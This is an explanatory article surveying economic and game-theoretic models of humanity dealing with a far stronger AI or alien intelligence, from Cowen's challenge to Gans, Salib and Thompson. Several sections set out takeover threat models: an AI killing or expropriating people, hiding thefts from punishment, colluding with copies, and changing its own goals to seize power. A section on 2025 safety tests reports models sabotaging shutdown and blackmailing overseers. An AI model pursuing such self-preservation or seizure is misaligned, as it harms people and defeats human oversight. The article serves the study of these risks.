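# Economic models of contact with a far more capable intelligence

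## What the models describe and how they are built

Economic models of contact are simplified mathematical accounts of what happens when humanity starts dealing with an agent far more capable than itself, however those dealings begin. An agent is anything that makes choices in pursuit of a goal. Most of the models date from the 2020s. They adapt older economic work on trade, taxation, crime and war between human parties by making one party far stronger, to show what changes.

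The more capable agent may be a superintelligence that people build or an extraterrestrial civilisation that they meet. *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2022) adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1998 definition of a superintelligence, which is roughly an agent that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every task. The two cases overlap, because Naudé expects that any extraterrestrial intelligence would most probably be artificial. However, a machine built on Earth starts out among human laws and firms, with goals that its makers at least tried to choose. A civilisation from another star has its own resources and an unknown history, and distance delays every message. The Dark Forest argument, that civilisations hide or strike first out of fear of one another, is set in these conditions.

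Contact with a machine could happen gradually, with no identifiable date. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a 2026 guide for researchers, lists among the risks a "gradual disempowerment", in which AI systems replace human work and judgement step by step until people can no longer steer the economy or the state.

A misaligned agent has goals that give no weight, or the wrong weight, to human welfare. An agent that values only copper, for example, would have a reason to take the copper from people's wiring even if it had no hostility toward them. The 2026 guide treats misalignment as a principal-agent problem, a concept familiar to economists. One party (the principal, typically an employer) hires another (the agent, typically a salesman) who has different aims and knows more about what is going on. With a superintelligence, the gap in knowledge could grow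 so large that the principal gets nothing out of the arrangement.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In several of the optimistic models, a strong agent would stop short of taking everything. That result allows for a world in which people live on indefinitely as the taxed subjects of a machine, which might well be an existential catastrophe under the second half of the definition.

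### How the literature began

Paul Krugman proposed two theorems of interstellar trade in 1978, half in jest, and for decades few economists went further. Naudé complained in 2022 that his fellow economists had written mostly about AI and jobs, and had left the risk of an AI catastrophe to others. He classed that risk as science fiction but thought economists should study it anyway.

The push for a formal model came from Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution. In March 2023, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had published *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks 2023), which argues for the claim in its title without one. Cowen replied on the blog the next month in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Cowen 2023), noting that evolutionary biology is full of models and asking for one here. He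 wanted it to reflect that people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least early on, so selection runs partly through human choice. He also wanted it to include the contracts people can offer AI systems to reward good work, as they do with employees.

Later that April, Cowen broadened his complaint in Marginal Revolution's *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (2023). He asked OpenAI's GPT-4, and then a number of well-informed people, for a refereed paper with a formal model or calibration showing that the risk from advanced AI is high. Nobody could name one. He argued that if the chance of disaster were 99 percent, or even 30 percent, someone ought to be able to model the basic mechanics, though he added that the absence of such a paper did not make the claims wrong. He repeated the challenge on Russ Roberts's EconTalk programme, in an episode he announced in *My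 Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), and said that not a single model existed. This was a slight overstatement, because the economist Joshua Gans had circulated a working paper on self-regulating artificial general intelligence in 2018.

Many AI safety researchers ignored Cowen's call for a formal model. Some thought the conceptual argument was simple enough not to need equations, and others expected that a modeller with enough free parameters could produce any answer. One reader sent Cowen a small simulation in which AI systems at first become better aligned, then rapidly worse once their ability to deceive exceeds humans' ability to oversee them. The reader and Cowen agreed that it was not real evidence. Another reply added the option of killing other traders to a textbook exchange economy.

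Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes gave the first reply from within economics. Cowen publicised it in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), remarking that "we finally have a model of some of these claims". In the model, profit-seeking firms use AI to automate production, including the production of more AI. Some machines favor making machines over making things people want. If owners could see perfectly what each machine was doing, they could remove these machines. Ely and Szentes found in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that without perfect transparency, such machines destabilize every efficient arrangement, and the only stable outcome under competition pushes human consumption down to catastrophic levels.

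Cowen responded by asking which assumptions to change. Ely and Szentes assume constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output. With rising costs, it would be harder for the machines to keep multiplying. As he read the draft, people could only destroy a bad machine on detecting it, and a richer set of contracts might do better. He also suggested modeling machines that multiply at the expense of other machines and leave people alone.

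Tyler Cowen had promised to pass on serious models of AI doom, but in November 2025 he shared one with the opposite message. His Marginal Revolution post *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* included the abstract of a paper by Henry Thompson, who argues that even a misaligned superintelligence would usually refrain from taking everything. Cowen wrote that the point was to build up a literature, not to treat any one paper as final.

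By 2026 the premise had become respectable. Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute described a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. Hundreds of economists, AI researchers and industry figures signed it, including Cowen, Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz.

### Six choices

A model of contact has to specify six things: what the strong agent wants, what each side owns, what each can produce, who can use force and what they lose by using it, how far ahead the strong agent looks, and how many strong agents there are. Suppose a human settlement holds 100 tonnes of copper and a far stronger agent arrives.

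Economists represent what the agent wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and assume that the agent picks the action with the highest expected number. This assumption is about the agent's behaviour and does not imply that it has feelings. Naudé notes that AI researchers build on the same theory, which is one reason the two fields can easily borrow from each other. The shape of the function can determine whether an agent fights. Suppose it can accept 90 tonnes of copper for certain or fight a war that yields 200 tonnes half the time and nothing otherwise. An agent that values every tonne equally fights, because the war yields 100 tonnes on average. An agent whose utility is the square root of its copper accepts the 90, because √90 is about 9.5 and half of √200 is about 7.1. A modeller can also include human welfare in the function, with a large or tiny weight.

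Each side's endowment is what it owns before any dealings. The settlement's copper would double the wealth of an agent with 100 tonnes, but would add only 0.01 percent to the wealth of an agent with a million tonnes. That gain is still above zero, so a rich agent that would lose nothing by taking the copper will take it. Great wealth protects the settlement only if the agent would lose something by taking the copper, or if it cares a little about the people.

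Adding production to a model makes future output matter. If the settlers mine another 10 tonnes every year, an agent that wipes them out loses those tonnes too. But it loses nothing if its own machines can mine the same ore at lower cost than the settlers, once the land and energy the settlers use are counted.

Now suppose the agent would lose the equivalent of 5 tonnes in damage and effort by taking the copper by force, while buying it would leave a net gain of 40. Taking it nets 95, so the agent takes it. If the loss from using force rises to 70, taking nets only 30, so the agent buys. Much of the disagreement between optimistic and pessimistic models comes from the size of this loss, which some authors set to zero. Disaster can also happen without force. In Ely and Szentes's model economy, ordinary competition between firms causes the harm.

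Next year's 10 tonnes matter to the agent only if it plans that far ahead, so an agent that intends to leave tomorrow has no reason to keep the mine working.

Having more than one strong agent can help or hurt the settlers. Two rivals might compete for the settlers by offering better terms, and economists tend to expect that powerful AI systems would check one another as people do. Pessimists reply that a few systems, each with something to gain from seizure, would coordinate and split the proceeds. Two rivals might also wreck the settlement while fighting over it.

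### Equilibrium, backward induction, discounting and repetition

An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, where no party could do better by changing only its own. Suppose two powers must each decide whether to arm. If neither arms, each gets 3. If only one arms, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both arm, each gets 1. Both arming is the only equilibrium, because each power gets more by arming, whatever the other does. Both would be better off if neither armed, but neither can bring that about alone. An equilibrium is therefore a prediction of what self-interested parties will choose, and the result may be bad for all of them.

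Backward induction is a way of solving a game in which the parties move in turn. The modeller works out what the last mover would do, then what the party before would do knowing that, and so on back to the start. Suppose an agent can buy a field for a net gain of 30 or seize it for a gain of 50. The settlers threaten to burn the field if the agent seizes it, which would leave the agent with nothing. Losing the field costs the settlers 50 and burning it would cost them 10 more, so they will not burn it once the agent has seized it. The agent foresees this and seizes the field. If the settlers had rigged the field to burn automatically when seized, the agent would gain nothing by seizing it and would buy it instead. The settlers would still prefer not to burn the field, but they could no longer back down.

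Discounting converts future payoffs into their value today. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit received one period later. At a yearly factor of 0.9, a payment of 100 next year is worth 90 now, and the same payment in two years is worth 81. A constant yearly income that starts today and never stops is worth the yearly amount divided by one minus the factor.

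Suppose seizure gives the agent 95 once, and trade gives it 8 a year forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the formula gives trade a value of 8 ÷ 0.1 = 80, so the agent seizes. With a factor of 0.95, trade is worth 8 ÷ 0.05 = 160, so the agent trades. Now add a 5 percent chance each year that the agent permanently stops needing the settlers. The effective factor drops to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and trade is worth about 82, so even the more patient agent seizes.

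Economists also discount when they ask what a society should do, and there the discount factor expresses a moral view. At a discount rate of 2 percent a year, the welfare of people a century from now counts about 13 percent as much as the same welfare today. The 2026 guide points out that someone who sets this rate to zero, so that future welfare matters as much as present welfare, may see the far future as the main thing at stake.

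In a repeated game, the same parties play the same game again and again. Suppose the two powers repeat their arms game with no known end, and each follows the rule "stay unarmed until the other arms, then arm for ever". Staying peaceful gives a power 3 every period, while arming gives it 4 once and 1 in every later period. Peace is worth at least as much as arming whenever the discount factor is one third or more, so even fairly impatient powers can keep the peace. The result depends on there being no known last round. If both sides know which round is last, they will arm in it, because no later round remains in which the other can retaliate. They then have no reason to hold back in the round before. By backward induction, the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they arm from the start.

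### What a model of something that has never happened can show

On EconTalk, Cowen drew a comparison with covid and climate change, where people can check a model they doubt against data. Nobody has data on contact with a superintelligence. The nearest substitutes are past encounters between unequal human societies, and how closely those resemble such contact is disputed.

Even without data, a model can settle whether a conclusion follows from its premises. If one consistent model has a misaligned superintelligence that leaves people alive, then misalignment does not logically entail extinction. If another has a superintelligence that could trade with people but kills them instead, then gains from trade do not guarantee safety. Neither model gives a probability. A model can also locate a threshold, such as the one third in the arms game, which shows which quantity people ought to be arguing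 about but does not supply its value.

A numerical forecast can still depend heavily on one assumption. The blogger titotal criticized the calculations behind the dates in AI 2027, a 2025 forecast of very fast progress toward superintelligence. By titotal's account, the forecasters gave about 40 percent probability to a curve that reaches infinity within a couple of years regardless of the starting level of ability, and a simple alternative that fitted the past equally well gave drastically different predictions. In Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025), Cowen took this as vindication of his demand for peer review and formal models. But AI 2027 already had a formal model, and titotal could find the assumption that drove its result because the assumptions were written down. The criticism concerned how the forecasters reached their dates and does not settle how fast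 AI will improve.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical essay whose title mocks the habit of quoting a personal probability of catastrophe, urges readers to scrutinise the assumptions and mathematics behind any precise-looking risk estimate. The advice also applies to precise-looking claims that the risk is low.

Some of those who answered Cowen thought a mathematical model was the wrong thing to ask for. No one has such a model of whether China and the United States will fight over Taiwan, they said; analysts run war games and consult experts. The objection is fair when the aim is to estimate probabilities but weaker when it is to understand incentives, because war games also rest on assumptions about what each side wants and can do, and their designers seldom state these as exactly as they would have to in an equation.

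Cowen has since looked for a test outside the models, and in 2026 he was asking people who worry about AI risk for predictions that an investor could act on. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, replied that the investment advice he had received from such people was mostly optimistic, such as "buy Nvidia", and had paid off well. Those returns are weak evidence for or against doom, because demand for AI chips would rise before either a good or a bad outcome, and nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out.

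A simple count of papers on each side may also be misleading. According to the 2026 guide, economists like to study trade-offs, so a model with an extreme outcome such as "take everything" (a corner solution) may be hard to publish. A model in which the strong agent picks a middling tax rate gives its author more to analyze. If journals favor such models, published work would lean toward worlds in which people survive, however likely survival really is.

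## When the stronger party can simply take

*A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk*, a short blog post replying to Cowen, gives one trader the option of killing the others. It starts with the exchange economy found in most graduate textbooks. Each consumer owns some of every good, nobody produces anything, and everyone prefers more to less. Consumers sell what they own at market prices and buy the best bundle they can afford. The economy is in equilibrium when, at those prices, total demand for each good equals the amount that exists.

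The author then makes one consumer a superintelligence and gives it an extra choice. Before trading starts, it can kill all the other consumers and keep their goods. Let k be 1 if it kills and 0 if it does not. Let p stand for the list of prices, e for the superintelligence's own endowment and E for everyone's endowments added together. The superintelligence picks k and a bundle of goods x to get the highest utility it can, subject to the budget

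p · x = (1 − k)(p · e) + k(p · E).

In the model, killing the weaker party always succeeds and uses up nothing. The stronger party can therefore spend the value of all the goods in the economy if it kills, but only the value of its own goods if it trades.

The author shows that there is always an equilibrium in which the superintelligence kills everybody, and that no other equilibrium gives it higher utility. After killing the others, the superintelligence can consume everything, and prices exist at which it wants exactly that. Trade cannot make it better off, because it can never get more of any good than the total. The author admits that adding the option to kill feels almost like cheating, but wanted a baseline because many people who comment on AI deny that killing everyone would be the best policy for most goals. The author suspects that these people actually disagree about something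 else, such as whether an AI could do it.

Suppose there are two goods, copper and grain. The superintelligence owns 9 units of copper and 1 of grain, and people own 1 of copper and 9 of grain. Each side's utility is the square root of the product of its copper and grain, so if they neither trade nor fight, each side has a utility of √9 = 3. If they trade 4 units of copper for 4 of grain, each side ends up with 5 of each good and a utility of 5. If the superintelligence kills the people and takes their goods, it has 10 of each good and a utility of 10.

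Tougher bargaining narrows the gap between what the superintelligence gets from trade and what it gets from seizure, but doesn't close it. Suppose the superintelligence could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. People would accept anything that gave them a utility above 3, so it could leave them slightly more than 3 units of each good and keep almost 7 of each. No voluntary deal can give it a utility above 7, while seizure gives it 10.

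If seizure destroys half of everything, the superintelligence is left with 5 of each good and does no better than it would by trading at market prices. Seizure stops being better than the take-it-or-leave-it deal once it destroys 30 percent. If the violence damages only the people's goods, it would have to destroy about 81 percent of them to make market trade as good as seizure. Losses from open conflict would therefore have to be roughly this large to deter a superintelligence, at least when the two sides start out equally rich.

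Production would change these calculations, as it did for the settlers' mine. Suppose people have not yet grown their 9 units of grain. Killing them now would leave the superintelligence with 10 units of copper and 1 of grain, for a utility of about 3.2, whereas trading after the harvest would give it a utility of 5. Seizure is better for the superintelligence only if its own machines can grow more than 1.5 units of grain, or if it can keep the people alive and take the harvest.

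### Selfish goals and the power to take

The other consumers in the exchange economy do not care about each other either, yet they do each other no harm. Under the first welfare theorem, trade between purely selfish people in competitive markets is efficient, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. Ely and Szentes obtain the same result for their machine economy under perfect transparency, where market prices lead even wildly misaligned machines to produce efficiently. The theorem assumes that everyone respects everyone else's property. In the exchange model, the harm comes from the extra choice k, which lets one party ignore property rights.

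*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the same point by applying a payment rule to Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that uses up the world in pursuit of its only goal, making as many paperclips as possible. Under the rule, a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, each party reports how much each option is worth to it. The mechanism picks the option with the highest total value and charges each party for the loss its presence imposes on the others. If another batch of paperclips is worth 3 to the AI and stopping production is worth 40 to everyone else, the mechanism stops production.

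This works because the AI values each additional paperclip less as it gets more of them, while the damage to everyone else grows. It also works only if the AI has to obey the mechanism, since a superintelligence that can seize the metal has no reason to bid for it.

### An agent that can have enough

The result that the superintelligence does best by killing everyone depends on its always wanting more. If it can use at most 5 units of each good, trade already provides them, so it gains nothing from seizure and is indifferent between the two. If seizure takes any effort, it trades. The blog post describes this as the only exception to the theorem and is fairly optimistic about building AI systems with wants that they can satisfy peacefully.

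A tie is weak protection, though. Even a small chance that people will one day switch the superintelligence off gives it a reason to kill them. In *I think we will be ok*, Gans describes meeting quite a few people at a National Bureau of Economic Research conference who worried that a superintelligence might kill everyone out of fear for its own existence.

A superintelligence with limited wants is also dangerous if the limit is high. If it can use 8 units of each good, seizure gives it a utility of 8 and the best possible deal gives it 7, so it seizes the goods. According to the blog post, an agent's needs might be finite and still include all of the Earth's land and atmosphere.

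Limited goals may also fail to limit an AI's use of resources. Bostrom imagines an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips. It can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so it keeps using resources to check. The blog post's author also expects AI systems with limited wants to lose out to systems with unlimited wants, both in influence on the world and in number of users.

### The jungle economy

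In the exchange model, the superintelligence must either kill everyone or trade; it cannot take what it wants and leave the rest. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) had already modelled that kind of taking among human beings. It replaces property rights with a ranking by strength that everybody knows. Anyone can take goods from anyone weaker, and taking costs nothing. An allocation of goods is an equilibrium if nobody wants to take anything that they are strong enough to take.

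In equilibrium, the strongest agent takes the bundle it likes best, the second strongest takes the best of what remains, and so on down the ranking. Suppose the superintelligence can use at most 6 units each of copper and grain. It takes 6 of each, and people are left with 4 of each and a utility of 4. That is less than they would get under trade, but more than the 3 they would have had alone, because the superintelligence gives up copper it has no use for. If it can use 10 units of each, people get nothing.

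Piccione and Rubinstein prove that under standard assumptions this equilibrium is efficient, just as a market equilibrium is. But an allocation that leaves the weakest with nothing can be efficient, because any improvement for them would make someone stronger worse off. They wrote the paper partly to poke fun at how economists praise markets. In one of their examples, a chief owns several houses and wants only gold, and merchants own gold and want only houses. In a market, the richest merchant gets the house he likes best, then the second richest chooses, and so on. If the merchants are ranked by strength instead of gold, they take the houses in that order and the chief isn't paid.

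Piccione and Rubinstein had to assume that each agent can consume only a limited amount. Without the limit, they write, the strongest would get everything and the equilibrium would be uninteresting. They defend the assumption by pointing to physical limits on what people can consume, but concede that the desire for wealth has no such limit. The defence is much weaker for a superintelligence, which could use almost any amount of metal or energy to build more machines.

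Even a superintelligence with limited wants could ruin people by accident. Piccione notes that a strong agent may have several ways to produce everything it wants, and it has no reason to choose the one that leaves the most for others. A superintelligence might cool its machines with the river that irrigates people's fields, even if seawater would have worked as well.

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Richter and Rubinstein, 2024), a book chapter that restates the model, includes seniority, charm and rhetoric as forms of power, so strength need not mean violence. A superintelligence that could persuade people to give up their property would fit the model as well as one with weapons.

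In the original jungle model, nobody trades. *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box* (Houba and Luttens, 2025) models a strong agent that can take goods from a weak one and then bargain with it, although some goods are out of the strong agent's reach. In the paper's example, there are two goods, and the weak agent starts with all 4 units of each. The strong agent can seize any bundle for which four times the amount of the first good plus three times the amount of the second is at most 16. Of these bundles, it prefers 2 units of the first good and 2⅔ of the second.

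If the strong agent can dictate the terms of the later bargain, however, it does better to seize 1 unit of the first good and all 4 of the second. It likes this bundle less, but the weak agent is left with 3 units of the first good and none of the second, the worst position the strong agent can put it in. The weak agent will then accept almost any trade. The strong agent ends up with 3¼ units of each good and the weak agent with ¾ of each, which satisfies the weak agent no more than its leftovers did.

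A strong agent that intends to trade may choose what to take based on how much the loss hurts the weak agent. The weak agent keeps something only because the strong agent cannot seize all of its property. If the strong agent could seize every bundle, the only equilibrium would leave the weak agent with nothing.

### Gans's self-regulating superintelligence

Joshua Gans applied the jungle economy to AI in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Gans asks whether a paperclip maximiser would take over the world, and finds conditions under which it would hold back. The paper appeared in *AI & Society* in 2026, but the model below comes from the February 2018 version.

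Gans ranks human beings by strength from 0 to 1 and gives each of them some resources. As in the original jungle, using power takes no resources and nobody can form coalitions. The model also includes one AI, which starts with no resources. If the AI is stronger than the strongest human, and would still gain from one more unit when it already owned everything, the only equilibrium is for it to own everything. It does not have to be stronger than all of humanity together, because people cannot combine against it.

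Gans then asks how the AI would get to this position. At first it can make paperclips only from certain metals, so most of the world's resources are useless to it, but research can make more of them usable. Suppose the world has 100 units of resources and that spending θ units on research makes 10√θ units usable. The AI spends until one more unit of research makes only one more unit usable. It therefore spends 25 units, which makes 50 usable, and it has no use for the rest. If research is twice as productive, the same spending makes all 100 units usable, and the AI wants them all.

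The AI also has to acquire strength, which costs resources. Suppose the 100 units are spread evenly over people of every strength from 0 to 1, and that reaching strength s costs 40s² units. Each step up in strength brings in more than it costs, so the AI raises its strength to 1. It spends 40 units on strength, takes all 100, and has 60 left for paperclips. If the cost is 80s² instead, the AI stops at a strength of 0.625, where the gain from the next step equals its cost. It takes 62.5 units from the weaker people, and the strongest three-eighths of humanity keep what they have. In general, Gans shows that the AI takes everything if each step in strength brings in more resources than it costs. It also takes everything if the marginal cost of strength rises at least as fast as the resources at each level, so long as the last step brings in at least as much as it costs.

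The AI must also have taken enough resources already to carry out each next step. It starts with nothing, so it must be able to take something from the weakest people without using any resources. Gans notes that philosophers usually explain this first step by supposing that the AI persuades people or sells them services.

So far, the AI in Gans's model improves itself directly, and the model is as grim as the exchange model. Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. The case for specialisation goes back to Charles Babbage, who argued in 1832 that people do mental work better when they divide it up.

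In Gans's model, a paperclip AI that wants to take over the world must switch on a second AI that seeks power. But the second AI would be stronger and have a different goal. It would take everyone's resources, including the paperclip AI's, and use them to gain more power, so no paperclips would get made. The paperclip AI foresees this by backward induction and never switches the second AI on. Gans calls this a control problem, and it is the same problem people face when they switch on an AI.

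The paperclip AI will still switch on AIs that specialise in research, because they have no power to take anything and it can withhold resources from them. The research AIs will not switch on a power-seeking AI either, for the same reason that the paperclip AI will not. The paperclip AI can then get resources only by voluntary trade, and Gans concludes that it cannot make people worse off. That goes slightly too far, because although nobody loses by trading with the AI, people who used to sell what it now sells more cheaply can still lose income.

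### Would the AI take the gamble?

Gans presented the argument to general readers in a post on his blog Digitopoly, *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* He wrote that the paperclip AI would have to be completely certain of keeping control, or it would worry that improving itself would lead to its own doom. But an AI that maximises expected utility does not need certainty, because it compares the paperclips it can make safely with a small chance of making vastly more.

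Suppose the AI can make 1,000 paperclips by trade. If it builds a power-seeker that stays loyal, it can make a trillion, and if the power-seeker turns on it, it makes none. How likely loyalty has to be depends on how much the AI values large numbers of paperclips:

| Value of n paperclips to the AI | Smallest chance of loyalty at which it takes the gamble |
|---|---|
| n | 1 in a billion |
| √n | about 1 in 32,000 |
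| ln(1 + n) | about 1 in 4 |

The usual paperclip maximiser values every paperclip equally, so it would gamble on almost any chance. Gans's result holds if betrayal is certain, as it is in his model, or if the AI values the trillionth paperclip much less than the thousandth.

Gans also assumes that people are less careful than the AI. In the blog post, he assumes that someone will switch on a dangerous AI whatever the risk. That person could just as easily switch on a power-seeking AI directly, and then the paperclip AI's caution would not matter. His argument covers AIs that start out with goals other than power.

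### Can an AI trust its copies and successors?

Gans himself raises two objections. One is that the paperclip AI might give the power-seeker a better goal, such as gathering resources and handing them over. He replies that the power-seeker would have to shut itself down permanently once it had finished. If it saw any chance that its maker might need it again, it would stay on, and if it saw any chance of needing more power, it would keep gathering power at its maker's expense.

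The other objection is that an AI might gain power without creating a separate agent. If it could rewrite itself and be sure of keeping its original goal, it would no longer face the control problem and would take over. Gans says his paper cannot settle whether this is possible, and he urges AI researchers and philosophers to work on it.

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, reaches a conclusion similar to Gans's without relying on Gans's two main assumptions. Those assumptions, both of which Salib regards as debatable, are that an AI can improve only by creating specialised power-seekers and that it cannot solve the problem of aligning them.

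An AI could run a million copies of itself to get helpers with the same goal, but Salib argues that copies can conflict even if their goals are worded identically. If each copy wants to maximise the metal that it bends itself, the copies compete with one another. He expects such goals to be the norm, because developers train an AI by rewarding what it does, not what happens elsewhere in the world. The copies would have no reason to fight if they wanted as many paperclips as possible to exist, no matter who makes them, which is the goal of Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. Salib adds that large groups, such as governments and companies, often behave in ways that none of their members intended.

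An AI could also train a more capable successor on the same reward it was trained on. Salib argues that this would not reliably reproduce the original AI's goal, because AI systems often learn a goal that only correlated with the reward during training. An AI rewarded for making paperclips might come to care about bending metal. Its successor might discover that casting is faster and come to care about casting. The original AI would then regard the successor as a failure, even though the successor makes more paperclips.

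Salib describes a simple case of this that Langosco and colleagues found. They rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world, and each chest took one key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

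An AI cannot easily get around this by copying its real goal into its successor. Its reward function is a piece of code, but the goal it learned is spread over billions of numerical parameters. To copy that goal without copying the whole system, it would have to understand its own workings, which is one of the main things human researchers need in order to align AI.

Salib then asks when an AI would have reason to hold back from improving itself. That depends on the order in which AI systems gain three abilities: to improve themselves, to recognise that a stronger AI could threaten them, and to align a stronger AI with their own goals. If they can improve themselves before they recognise the danger, they start immediately and stop only when they see the risk. If they recognise the danger first, they wait until they have solved alignment. If they can align a stronger AI before gaining the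 other two abilities, they improve as far as they can without stopping.

Salib thinks that recognising the danger is the easiest of the three and alignment the hardest, so he expects a long pause. He predicts that AI progress will level off for a while at roughly human ability, at least if the choice is left to AI systems. But companies can train the next system even if the current one would prefer to wait. The worst case for people would be a superintelligence that solved alignment for its own purposes, because it could build stronger successors loyal to itself and would no longer have the reason to hold back that Gans describes.

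Competition is another problem, because each AI might prefer that nobody build stronger successors, yet build one for fear that a rival will. Salib argues that AIs may be better than people at escaping this trap. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe one way they could. AI agents may be able to read each other's source code and base their choices on it. If two agents both ran a program that cooperates only with identical programs, neither would gain by cheating, even in a game played only once.

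The same skill could make AIs more dangerous to people by helping them act as a group. Gans rules this out by assumption, so in his model a thousand copies that each have no strength also have none together. Hadfield and Koh report that independent pricing algorithms have learned, in experiments and in real markets, to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

### Do AI systems maximise utility?

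Every model in this section assumes that the strong agent maximises utility. Hadfield and Koh reviewed the evidence for this in December 2025 and found it insufficient, even for the AI systems of the time. In their view, developers build systems to optimise, but nobody can be sure what a given system is optimising. Developers cannot write down everything they want in a reward, just as an employer cannot write a contract that covers everything.

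There is some evidence that AI systems behave like the agents in economics textbooks. Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that the choices of large language models, systems trained to predict text, were consistent with maximising expected utility. Deng and colleagues found in 2024 that language models bargaining with each other came close to what game theory predicts. But Hadfield and Koh point out that these models learned from economics textbooks and accounts of how people behave. They may have been reproducing textbook behaviour, which would tell us little about how they would act in situations no textbook describes.

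Other findings point the opposite way. In 2025, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell questioned whether language models have stable preferences at all. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write computer code with security holes, and its behaviour changed in areas unrelated to code. When a user described trouble with a spouse, the model suggested hiring an assassin. A utility function that narrow training can change so much is a poor guide to the system's future behaviour.

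Safety tests in 2025 also found behaviour that looks like self-preservation. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. Both behaviours are consistent with an agent protecting its ability to pursue a goal, but also with a system imitating the AIs in science fiction, and the tests do not clearly distinguish between these explanations.

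The two main models in this section assume different degrees of rationality. In the exchange model, the superintelligence only has to prefer 10 units of each good to 5 and act on that preference once. Gans's AI must foresee what a power-seeker would do, keep the same goal throughout, and reject a tempting plan because of a danger several steps ahead. If AI systems turn out to be inconsistent, that would weaken his case for optimism more than it would weaken the exchange model's warning.

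Inconsistent preferences can increase the danger over time, because killing everyone cannot be undone. Suppose an AI that could seize everything usually has no wish to, but has a 1 percent chance each year of changing its preferences and doing so. The chance that it seizes everything within a century is about 63 percent.

A system that does not pursue any goal very hard may never try to take everything. The exchange model paper agrees that the language models of the time were not best described as utility maximisers, but doubts that this will last. Systems that search through many possible actions and pick the one that best serves a goal perform better, so companies have a reason to build them. Hadfield and Koh describe building AI agents as a goal across Silicon Valley, and OpenAI released one, the programming agent Codex, in May 2025.

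They also suggest that an AI might change its own preferences on purpose, because a future self with different preferences would serve its present goal better. A paperclip AI could make itself want power until it had seized the world's metal. If it could be sure of changing back afterwards, it could gain power without losing its original goal, a case that Gans sets aside.

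## Sanctions, escape and patience as restraints

In the exchange model, the superintelligence gains by killing everyone partly because the model ends after one round of trade, so nothing people might have made later counts. Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, takes the future into account in *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence*, which Cowen publicised in November 2025. Thompson asks what selfish reasons a misaligned superintelligence could have to leave people something. Gans had argued that an AI would fear its own helpers. Thompson considers a case he regards as harder, in which the superintelligence can control its helpers.

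Thompson works through four games in which a superintelligence wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. People have less protection in each successive game.

### Sanctions

In the first game, people still have a government that can punish the superintelligence. The superintelligence moves first and either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, people either do nothing or take the zinc back and punish the superintelligence. They might fine it, limit its electricity or computing power, cut off its internet access, or keep a bond it posted earlier.

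The superintelligence prefers unpunished theft to buying, and buying to punished theft. People most prefer to be paid. If they are robbed, they punish only when punishing costs them less than the theft did. If a theft costs them 50 and punishment costs 30, they will punish, so the superintelligence foresees this and buys the zinc. If punishment costs 80, they won't, and it steals. Thompson accepts that people may have to tolerate some theft by AI, just as societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much.

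A superintelligence could exploit that tolerance by stealing a little at a time. If each theft costs people 5 and each punishment costs them 30, no single theft is worth punishing, but twenty thefts cost them 100. Bonds are a good defence because people who already hold the superintelligence's money can punish it at almost no cost.

Thompson also assumes that punishment always works. Suppose that unpunished theft is worth 100 to the superintelligence, buying is worth 40 and punishment is worth −60. If people catch and punish theft with probability q, theft is worth 100 − 160q on average, so the superintelligence buys only if q is at least 0.375. People could miss more thefts than they catch and still deter it. But a superintelligence would be far better at hiding thefts than people are at finding them, so people may not achieve even this rate.

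### Fleeing to a rival

In the second game, no government can punish a superintelligence, but there are several equally strong superintelligences. Each can steal freely in its own territory and nowhere else, and people can move between territories.

The idea that moving can discipline a ruler comes from Charles Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), which argues that people reveal which local services they want by where they live. Parents pick a town with good schools, and golfers pick one with a municipal course. With enough towns to choose from, moving reveals demand roughly as buying does in a shop. Tiebout was replying to economists who had argued that governments could not learn from any market how much to spend on shared goods such as police and parks, because people who want them have a reason to understate what they would pay.

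Tiebout needed seven assumptions:

- people can move freely;
- they know what each town offers;
- there are many towns;
- nobody is tied to a place by a job;
- one town's services do not affect people in another;
- each town has an ideal size, set by something it cannot expand, such as its beach;
- towns below that size try to attract newcomers.

Several of these look doubtful for people ruled by superintelligences. A zinc mine cannot move, and a superintelligence could mislead its subjects about life in neighboring territories. Its pollution could also cross the border. A rival would want refugees only if their work was worth more to it than the land and energy they used.

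Each year in Thompson's version, the local superintelligence can buy zinc, steal all of it, or skim a share small enough that people stay. People then do nothing, resist or flee, and those who flee take some of their capacity to make zinc with them. Resistance never helps, because the superintelligence is immune to it.

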